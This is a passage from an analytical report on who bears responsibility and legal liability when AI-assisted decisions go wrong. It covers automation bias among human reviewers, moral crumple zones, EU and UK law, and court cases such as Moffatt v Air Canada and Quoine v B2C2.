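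Managers may expect more protection from a human adviser than the evaluators' behaviour suggests they would get. Leib and colleagues cite 2023 research by Aschauer and colleagues, which found that experienced managers prefer human advisers to algorithms when they want to share responsibility for a decision. This fits the motive Harvey and Fischer inferred when people sought advice on their riskiest judgments. That preference makes sense if a manager wants someone beside her who can defend the advice when the finance director asks questions, but less sense if she hopes for a lighter punishment.

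### Doctors in front of mock jurors

Deciding how much of a stranger's bonus to take away is very different from deciding a lawsuit. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an online experiment that came a little closer to a lawsuit. About 2,000 US adults each read about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation.

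Participants judged the doctor more leniently if he accepted the system's recommendation of standard treatment, but showed no similar leniency if he rejected its recommendation of the unusual treatment and gave the standard one. This is surprising, because keeping to standard practice is a doctor's traditional defence against a claim of negligence. Participants apparently gave some weight to the system's recommendation as well as to standard practice.

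Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. Participants sided with the patient more often when an AI system had detected the abnormality than when the AI had also missed it or the radiologist had worked without AI. They were not clearly more likely to side with the radiologist when the AI had also missed the abnormality than when no AI was used.

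These results resemble the punishments in the carbon-offset experiment, where ignoring good advice made a bad decision look worse. They also give people a reason to follow a system against their own judgment. Suppose the credit manager's chatbot advises her to refuse a customer she has good reason to trust. If she approves the credit and the customer pays, few people will look at the chatbot's advice, but if the customer defaults, the finance director will find a written warning that she ignored. Refusing protects her from blame, though the wholesaler may lose a good customer. A director who wants honest judgments from his staff would have to ask about the good customers they refused as well as the bad ones they approved.

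Mock jurors who read a short description online do not hear expert witnesses, cross-examination or a judge's instructions, and do not have to agree with eleven other people. The experiments show which facts affect a layperson's first reaction, but not how often patients would win such cases. In many countries, a judge rather than a jury would decide them.

### Whom managers hold responsible

Companies have to decide who answers for an AI error before they can know how a court will react, and managers disagree about who it should be. The Wharton School and the consulting firm GBK Collective surveyed business leaders for Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (October 2026). According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, more than 1,000 managers, directors, executives, owners and founders took part. About a quarter said the employee using the AI system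 should answer for a serious mistake, about a quarter chose that employee's manager, and about a quarter chose the company's risk team. Roughly one in ten blamed the vendor, and about as many did not know.

Many respondents may not have considered the question. Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the report, said the most common answer he got from senior leaders was that they had never thought about who was responsible. *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, relays his remark from Bloomberg. It also reports that 48 percent of the managers surveyed let AI do work that a person must approve before it takes effect, 35 percent use it only for suggestions or drafts, and 17 percent let it act on its own with monitoring or spot checks. Respondents therefore disagreed about responsibility even though most of them still had a person making or approving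 each decision.

Entrepreneur also reports an error at a large American retailer, described by Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software. An employee used AI to automate emails to customers, and a mistake in the instructions led the system to send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. Walter did not name the retailer, and his company has an interest in such stories. But the case shows why a single answer to the survey question about whom to blame may not be enough, because it does not separate the duties of the people involved. The employee can explain the instructions, the manager can explain why nobody tested them, and the risk team can explain why the system could email 18,000 people without anyone's approval.

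Workers who use the systems face the same uncertainty. The software company Asana surveyed 2,025 office workers in the United States and Britain in 2025, and a third said they had no idea whom to contact about a problem with AI, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability*. The article also cites Wharton's previous report, also from 2025, which found that a third of companies had no individual role accountable for AI.

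What a company calls its AI system may also affect whom managers blame. Emma Wiles of Boston University and three researchers at Boston Consulting Group gave human resources and finance managers documents with deliberate errors. According to SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026), the researchers told some managers that the documents came from an unnamed AI tool, some that they came from a human colleague called Alex, and some that they came from an AI team member called Alex-3. The documents were the same in every case.

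The label made little difference across the whole sample. But managers whose companies already treated AI as an employee checked the documents 16 percent less intensively when they thought Alex-3, rather than an AI tool, had written them. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, that treating AI as an employee also shifted accountability away from people. Wiles said in an interview in Infobae, *Apenas empezamos a comprender los riesgos del uso de la IA* (2026), that she thought the managers did not see it as their job to catch an AI employee's errors, and that they could blame the technical team or the executives who had brought the AI employees in.

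An effect that appears only in a subgroup is weaker evidence than one that appears in the whole sample. The researchers counted 813 responses as reliable, and 23 percent of the managers they surveyed worked for companies that listed AI agents on their organisation charts. If the share was the same among the reliable responses, the result depends on about 190 people spread across three versions of the task. Companies that put AI on their charts may also differ in other ways, such as having staff who trust AI more. So the experiment gives a wholesaler little reason to add an agent to its chart, but it doesn't show that doing so would make its managers careless.

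### Why the results conflict

Wiles's managers shifted responsibility towards the machine, but other researchers have found the opposite. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* describes research in which a pair made a morally serious mistake and it was unclear which of them was responsible. People assigned more responsibility to a human who had worked with an AI system than to one who had worked with another human, even when they were judging themselves. The researchers attributed this to people seeing AI as less free to choose, and so looking to the human for the decision. In related research, people blamed the human more for the AI's mistake simply because a manual mode existed.

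Evaluators in the carbon-offset experiment also left slightly more responsibility with the decision-maker when the adviser was an AI system, while participants in the earlier die-roll experiment made no such distinction when they judged themselves. Differences in what each group was judging may help reconcile these results. An adviser leaves the choice to someone else, and so does a machine with a manual mode, at least to an observer who thinks the human could have taken over. An AI employee with a name and a job seems to have done the work already, so a manager may feel that she is checking somebody else's product. That would explain why the label mattered only in companies that had given AI systems a place among the staff, but nobody has tested this explanation by varying all these conditions in one experiment.

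People can also accept responsibility without acting on it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of what influences drivers' decisions to take back control of a self-driving car. Respondents generally accepted that they were responsible when using such a car. But the more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of their surroundings to take over if something went wrong. Their sense of being in control had no significant effect on whether they intended to take over. Similarly, a credit manager might say she is responsible for her agent's approvals but never check its log.

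Most of these experiments involved tiny amounts of money. A participant in the die-roll studies could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, and the money came from a research budget. Someone who would lie for 25 cents might not lie for a bonus of 25,000 euros if he could lose his job, and someone else might lie only for the larger sum. Köbis and colleagues note that behaviour in the die-roll task predicts dishonesty elsewhere, such as travelling without a ticket, and that the tax task has a good record of matching how real taxpayers behave. The tasks are therefore reasonable measures of a person's honesty, but they don't establish that a dial would cut honesty from 95 to 15 percent in a company where colleagues can see the setting.

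Random assignment makes small tasks informative. The people who got a dial were otherwise much like those who had to write rules, so the method of giving instructions very probably caused the difference in cheating. A wholesaler could use that finding by making managers state an agent's approval rules in full, even without knowing how large the effect would be among its own staff.

The punishment experiment also left out the part of accountability that matters most to the credit manager, which is having to explain his decision. Its evaluators saw a choice, a type of advice and its source, and then took money away. They could not ask the decision-maker why he had followed the advice or what he had done to check it. A finance director can ask both questions, and may treat a manager who tested the chatbot on last year's customers quite differently from one who pasted in the accounts and copied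 out the answer.

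## When a human reviewer can carry responsibility

In Wharton's survey, almost half the managers said their companies let AI do work that a person must approve before it takes effect. That person is a reviewer, someone who approves, corrects or rejects an AI system's output. If the wholesaler adds a reviewer to its credit process, the reviewer's name will be on the approval when the customer defaults, and the finance director will probably question him first. The reviewer can give a useful answer only if he was in a position to judge the application.

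### What a reviewer needs

An approval counts as a judgment if the reviewer could have reached a different conclusion and acted on it. To do so, the reviewer needs information, competence, time, and the authority to refuse without being penalized.

| Condition | Met | Unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Information | He sees the accounts, the payment record and a note of the system's known weaknesses | He sees a score and a green button |
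| Competence | He can read accounts and has practised on the system's typical errors | He moved from the warehouse last week |
| Time | He can finish reading before he has to decide | The next file opens after 20 seconds |
| Authority to refuse | His refusal stops the order | His refusal sends the sales team a comment, and the goods leave anyway |
| No penalty for refusing | Nobody's bonus depends on how often he agrees with the system | His manager ranks reviewers by speed, and only refusals need a written explanation |

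Fear of blame can also act as a penalty, since the mock-juror studies suggest that people judge a bad decision more harshly if an AI system had advised against it.

Philosophers developed a more general version of these conditions in the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners want people to keep "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that having a person in the loop is not enough for such control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on helps to cause the outcome, but may have too little information or too few options to influence it. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, called tracking and tracing.

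Tracking means that the whole decision-making system, including the people who operate it, responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. One of their examples is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A credit system could fail similarly if it rated customers highly for ordering often. It would then give a good rating to a customer who has started ordering more because other suppliers have cut them off. A reviewer can repair the tracking if he notices the problem and can stop the order, so he needs all five conditions in the table.

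Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and how it might affect others, and to understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which everyone means well but nobody meets this condition. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The wholesaler would have the same problem if its software developers knew that the score was unreliable for new companies and expected the reviewer to allow for it, while the reviewer knew he would have to answer for his approvals but thought the score was reliable for all companies. Giving him more time would not help much, because he would not know what to look for.

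A reviewer has some responsibility for accepting the conditions he works under. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot should check, before taking charge, whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for a collision that he can no longer prevent. If he checked properly but someone earlier in the process had failed to do their job, that person may be responsible. A reviewer who tells the credit manager in writing that he can't read the accounts in the time allowed can justify his conduct to the finance director, but a manager who told him to carry on anyway can't.

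Tracking and tracing do not require a person to approve each decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people can sometimes control a system by restricting where it operates, for instance by giving self-driving cars separate lanes if the cars can't deal safely with cyclists. Approving each decision gives people control only if reviewers notice errors.

### What reviewers miss

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; since published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*) reports an experiment on what makes it better or worse. The researchers asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves so they could plant errors. Each participant saw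 ten tables. The first three served as a treatment, and their figures were either all correct or all wrong. The researchers scored participants on the other seven, four of which contained an error.

Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66 percent. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, accuracy was about the same in both groups. The extra step therefore made people more inclined to accept figures without making them less accurate overall. That would still matter to a wholesaler that loses much more by accepting a bad customer than by refusing a good one. Beck and colleagues suggest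 having one group of people judge whether outputs are correct and another fix the ones they reject. They also ask whether loan officers would behave similarly if they had to document each rejection of an AI recommendation, which the experiment did not test.

Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate. But fewer than half the participants answered the survey about attitudes, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so the result doesn't show that making reviewers more sceptical would improve their work. Promising a 75 pence bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Nor did the accuracy of the first three figures, although *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research showing that early experience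 with a system strongly shapes how people use it later.

How often participants caught an error depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82 percent of mistyped figures and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the accounting rules. On another table, 79 percent rejected a figure that was correct under a rule they did not know. A reviewer may therefore look reliable because he catches obvious mistakes, while missing most of those that take expertise to spot.

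The participants were ordinary online workers, and specialists seem to do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that suited their work. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since many of the studies that found bias asked for predictions, which are harder to check.

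*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice at a rate of 9.0 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for the cadets. The experiment did not test whether participants overlooked a problem because the system had failed to mention it. A credit reviewer faces that danger whenever an agent does not report that a page of the accounts is missing.

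AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. The researchers checked whether each estimate fell above or below 25 percent. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38, or about 7 percent of all assessments. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate. There were too few cases for a formal statistical test, so the effect of time pressure is uncertain.

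These percentages are not directly comparable. The 7 percent is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, whereas Beck and colleagues measured the share of planted errors that people caught. Unlike the participants checking emissions figures, the medical experts also had their own opinion before they saw the AI's. To work out how many errors get past a reviewer, the wholesaler needs to know what share of errors the reviewer catches.

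### How many errors get through

Suppose a larger wholesaler receives 1,000 credit applications a day, and an AI agent proposes a decision on each. A single reviewer with six hours a day for the task has about 22 seconds per application. If he needs five minutes to read the accounts and the payment record, the day's applications take just over 83 hours to review, and the wholesaler needs 14 reviewers.

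The number of errors that get past the reviewer is *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*), where *N* is the number of applications, *e* is the share that the agent gets wrong and *d* is the share of those errors that the reviewer detects. With 1,000 applications a day and an error rate of 5 percent, the agent makes 50 errors a day. The table shows how many remain after review at some of the detection rates that Beck and colleagues found.

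| Share of errors detected | What the rate represents | Errors that get through each day |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The reviewer approves everything | 50 |
| 31% | Errors that require knowledge of the rules | 34.5 |
| 77% | Figures from the wrong year or category | 11.5 |
| 82% | Mistyped figures | 9 |
| 95% | An ambitious target | 2.5 |

Participants in that experiment spent an average of 48 seconds on each scored table, more than twice the 22 seconds the lone credit reviewer has for each application, and a table of emissions is much shorter than a set of accounts. His detection rate for anything subtle could therefore be well below 31 percent. If so, the finance director can learn very little about an application from his approval, and blaming him for a particular default would mostly mean blaming him for how little time he had.

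Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. If a reviewer wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct decisions, he adds *N* × (1 − *e*) × *f* errors. A reviewer who catches 77 percent of 50 daily errors corrects 38.5 a day on average. If he also wrongly changes 10 percent of the 950 correct decisions, he adds 95 errors, and the wholesaler makes more mistakes with him than without him. He reduces the total number of errors only if *f* is below about 4 percent.

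Whether a reviewer is worth having depends on which mistakes he makes as well as how many, because the two kinds of mistake may differ in cost. In the earlier example of goods that cost 180,000 euros, a default costs nine times what a sale earns. If every error he catches would have ended in a default, and every correct decision he overturns would have been a profitable sale, he could wrongly refuse up to about 36 percent of good customers before the review lost money.

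### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who must answer for a system that they can hardly influence. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

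One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Newspapers attributed the accident mainly to human error. The operators had made serious mistakes, but partly because the plant's designers had not given them the right information.

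Her more recent case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car hit as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The preliminary federal investigation found that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg correctly, and that Volvo's automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. According to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, the car detected her but did not stop or alert Vasquez. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that she would not rule out charges against the driver.

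Elish wrote before prosecutors had charged anyone. In 2019 they announced they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and in September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. The case ended in July 2023, when she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, but paying compensation did not mean accepting criminal blame.

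Vasquez deserved some of the blame. Federal investigators found that she had been watching television on her phone (Riess and Sottile, *Uber self-driving car test driver pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*). She could have watched the road, and she had the authority and the means to brake. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly. Elish cites research on pilots showing that their awareness generally declines as automation increases, and that people are poor at taking over suddenly in an emergency. Uber could have kept the Volvo's automatic braking on, so that Herzberg's life did not depend entirely on one person paying attention. The criminal case took almost no account of Uber's choices.

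Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians entered commands quickly. A software error made the machine report that it had not delivered the dose, so the technicians gave it again. Patients and their families sued the manufacturer, and the press described the accidents as a computer mistake. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault unless patients complained of pain. The accidents also became public slowly, after months of inquiries had assigned responsibility to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form more easily right after a highly publicised accident, when people look for an explanation and an operator is close at hand.

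A credit default is a much smaller event, but the reviewer's name will still be the easiest to find. If the finance director also asks who decided that one person should check 1,000 applications, he may learn more about why the loss happened.

### Ben Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green thinks governments should stop treating human oversight as the main safeguard against bad algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight and identifies two flaws. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect, because they are poor at judging which outputs to override. The policies also make it easier to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, since officials and vendors can point to the person who checks the output. If the checks do not work, the public gets a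 false sense of security, and responsibility shifts from the institutions that chose the algorithm to the staff who use it.

Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that the people who review automated decisions on platforms are often on a tight schedule with many cases to get through.

The second flaw he identifies also applies to companies. A wholesaler that would reject an agent with a 5 percent error rate might buy it assuming a reviewer will catch the errors. If the reviewer catches 31 percent of them, the wholesaler has accepted an error rate of almost 3.5 percent that nobody chose.

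Better design may fix much of what goes wrong in human review. The studies of specialists support this, since people who know the task are less inclined to follow bad advice. Reviewers could also record their own judgment before seeing the system's, or get help in forming accurate expectations of what it can do. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a system for evaluating AI applications that shows reviewers a label suggested by a language model but makes them select one from the full list instead of approving or rejecting the suggestion. This is meant to reduce automation bias, but the paper reports no test of whether it does, and a reviewer who is too busy may select the suggested label every time. Several of the other remedies are also promising but unproven.

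Green's position is compatible with this reply. He wants public agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the human oversight they propose. The public should then be able to examine and approve the agency's case. He would therefore accept a reviewer who demonstrably catches errors. He and the defenders of better-designed review disagree mainly about who has to prove that it works, and he seems right about this. A company that relies on a reviewer to justify using an AI system is making a claim about how often the reviewer catches errors, and it can measure this.

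The credit manager could not measure it from defaults alone, because customers the reviewer refused never get the chance to pay. But she could plant files with known errors among the real ones, as Beck and colleagues suggest for future experiments. If the reviewer caught 77 of 100 planted errors, his true rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 68 and 84 percent. She would need to plant both difficult and easy errors, on days when he has his usual number of files. She would also need to plant correct decisions that look odd, to find out how many he wrongly overturns.

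### What the law asks of reviewers

European law already distinguishes real review from a reviewer merely signing off. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

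An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every output. In guidance they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement, and that oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidance covers three of the five conditions directly. It does not set a minimum review time, but a reviewer with 22 seconds can hardly consider all the relevant data.

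In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but it gave only general information, saying the details were a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the lender decided whether to grant the loan.

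The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection. The lender's decision might fall outside Article 22 because a person had made it, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it. So having an employee make the final decision doesn't necessarily take it outside Article 22. If the employee almost always follows the score, the law may treat the score as the decision. The ruling fits the idea of tracing well, since it places responsibility with the people who understand the system.

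The GDPR protects people rather than companies, so Article 22 does not normally cover a wholesaler's refusal of credit to a limited company, but it might cover a refusal to a sole trader.

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override or disregard the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

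These duties match the list of conditions fairly closely, but the Act sets no limit on how many cases a reviewer may handle and no minimum for how many errors he must catch. A reviewer who is aware of automation bias may also still give in to it. A deployer could train its reviewers and give them a button to reject outputs, yet leave them too little time to use it. "Support" might reasonably include enough time and protection from penalties for refusing, but regulators and courts would have to interpret it that way.

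The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, so a lender that scores individuals cannot wait until December 2027 to make its human reviews meaningful.

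California addressed a narrower problem in 2026 by banning employers from firing people solely on an AI system's decision. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar ban in October 2025. Such bans are difficult to apply because it is hard to determine how much a person must do before the decision is no longer the system's alone. A supervisor who signs every dismissal the software proposes would fail the European test of meaningful involvement. A supervisor who reads each employee's file, hears the employee's side and sometimes rejects the proposed dismissal would have a much better claim to have made the decision.

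## Who is liable when a decision made with AI causes harm

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. The site's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could still apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt trusted the chatbot, paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two full-price flights and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

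Rivers (2024), deciding *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, held the airline liable for inaccurate information from its chatbot. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

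The ruling does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and it relied on contract terms that it never produced. A company with a prominent warning and a better legal defence might do better, though perhaps not by much. Google's AI-written search summaries falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), Google argued before the Regional Court of Munich that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. In June 2026 the court held Google directly liable, treating the summaries as Google's own statements. Both decisions treated the company as the speaker, though philosophers may doubt that a company speaks through its chatbot.

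### If an employee had given the answer

If an Air Canada employee had given Moffatt the same answer by phone, the airline would probably have been liable on a different basis, vicarious liability, which makes employers answer for wrongs their employees commit at work. The employee may be liable as well. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), a surveyor carelessly valued a house while employed by a firm that later went bankrupt, and England's Court of Appeal let the buyer recover her loss from him personally.

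Nobody can sue an AI system, and using one can also make it harder to sue an employer. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of judges and lawyers, published a statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. The statement is not binding, but judges have directly adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal Cheek's *Lawyers risk being sued for failing to use AI* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Final Legal Statement On Liability For AI Harms* reports the taskforce's view that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because it is not a legal person, but that an employer can still be liable if an employee acted wrongfully while using it.

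This matters most when the organisation was careful. Suppose the credit manager's deputy tells another supplier that a customer always pays on time, although the ledger in front of him shows otherwise. If he owed the supplier a duty of care, the wholesaler is liable for his carelessness however well it trained him. If an AI agent sends the same message, the supplier has to show that a person was careless, for example by skipping tests or ignoring complaints. If everyone took reasonable care, the supplier may recover nothing. Replacing a person with a system can therefore leave victims worse off even if the system makes no more mistakes than the person did.

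Courts might narrow this gap with non-delegable duties, a topic the taskforce expanded in its final version (Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability*, 2026). An organisation with such a duty must see that care is taken, whoever does the work. A school, for example, can owe one to its pupils when it hires an outside swimming teacher. But these duties apply only in a limited set of relationships, which is unlikely to include a wholesaler's dealings with another supplier.

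### When the vendor is the agent

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, which excludes AI "agents". Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A company therefore cannot argue that its software was pursuing its own purposes, as it sometimes can about an employee.

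The vendor that supplies the software is a legal person, however, and it can be an agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and been rejected every time. He alleged that the software's screening discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let his claim continue on the theory that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional role of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. She distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet or an email program, which employers may use in hiring but which takes no part in the decision.

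Her ruling helps applicants who cannot tell whether the employer's settings or the vendor's model caused their rejection, because they can sue both. But Mobley still has to prove discrimination. The theory also depends on American employment laws that extend an employer's duties to its agents, so it does not make software vendors liable for their customers' decisions in general.

### Proving carelessness

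A person who cannot rely on a contract or a special statute usually has to claim in negligence. She must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. AI can make each of these harder to prove.

A duty is easiest to show when someone is physically injured. For purely financial loss, a claimant who relied on a statement must normally meet the *Hedley Byrne* test of assumed responsibility. The taskforce thinks that a business is likely to be liable if it presents a chatbot as speaking for it. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that companies that build general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain. Mondaq's *AI Liability* says that developers are more exposed if they have created a "source of danger", as are application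 developers that provide software updates, which could support an argument that they have assumed a continuing duty.

The standard of care is less settled. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) lists open questions, including how often a business should test a chatbot and when failing to supervise it becomes negligent. For professionals, the taskforce compares the defendant with a reasonable member of the same profession. A solicitor might be negligent for using an AI tool without testing it. Refusing to use AI also carries risk. A solicitor might be negligent for failing to tell a client that AI could review a large volume of documents, and an auditor for not using it to look for anomalies in more transactions than people could check.

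To prove causation, the claimant must normally show that careful conduct would have prevented her loss. Suppose the wholesaler never tested its agent, and the agent wrongly reports a customer as insolvent. The wholesaler might reply that a reasonable test of 500 files would have found nothing, because the fault affects only one file in 10,000. Such a test would have missed the fault about 95 percent of the time. To win a claim based on carelessness, the customer would have to show that the wholesaler should reasonably have run a larger test or that it was careless in some other way. She would need the logs, the settings and the version of the model, all of which other people hold.

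The taskforce expects the ordinary causation test to cope with AI in general. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, welcomed its work but said that proving what caused AI harm needs to be easier (quoted in CMS, *Who pays when AI causes harm?*, 2026). The two positions are compatible, since the law can be clear about what a claimant must prove even if she cannot afford to prove it. A customer whom an agent has privately classed as a bad risk has no evidence comparable to Moffatt's screenshot of the false statement.

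### Whose knowledge counts

Some claims and defences depend on what a party knew, and these are hard to apply when two programs dealt with each other. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2, a trading firm, used an algorithm to quote prices. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, for use when the algorithm could not get enough market data. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut off the usual prices. Quoine's software, which was closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, bought ether from B2C2 at the fallback price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

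Quoine argued that the trades were void because B2C2 knew, or should have known, that the buyers were making a fundamental mistake. Neither program knew anything in the relevant sense, so the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the algorithm and up to the time of the trades. They found that he had not expected that only someone acting by mistake would ever accept the fallback price, so B2C2 won its contract claim. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He considered it obvious that such a trader would have recognised a serious mistake.

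The majority's test suited B2C2's algorithm, which always produced the same output from the same input. It works less well for an AI agent whose designers cannot predict what terms it will accept. Suppose the wholesaler's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent and agrees to pay ten times the normal price for a delivery. Perhaps nobody at the supplier thought about that price. Under Lord Mance's test, the court could still ask whether a reasonable person at the supplier would have seen the error.

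If the mistake does not invalidate the contract, the wholesaler may have to pay. Dickinson Wright notes that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows software to form a binding contract without human review.

False statements raise the same difficulty. To sue for deceit, a claimant must show that the defendant made the statement knowing it was false, or not caring whether it was true. Young argues in *When chatbots mislead* that autonomous AI challenges the principles of misrepresentation because they depend on human intention and agency. The taskforce accepts that a company could be liable even for a chatbot's fraudulent statement if the chatbot made it on the company's behalf or the company adopted it. The claim would be easiest to prove if someone at the company had learned that the statement was false and let the chatbot keep repeating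 it.

### What the provider's terms do

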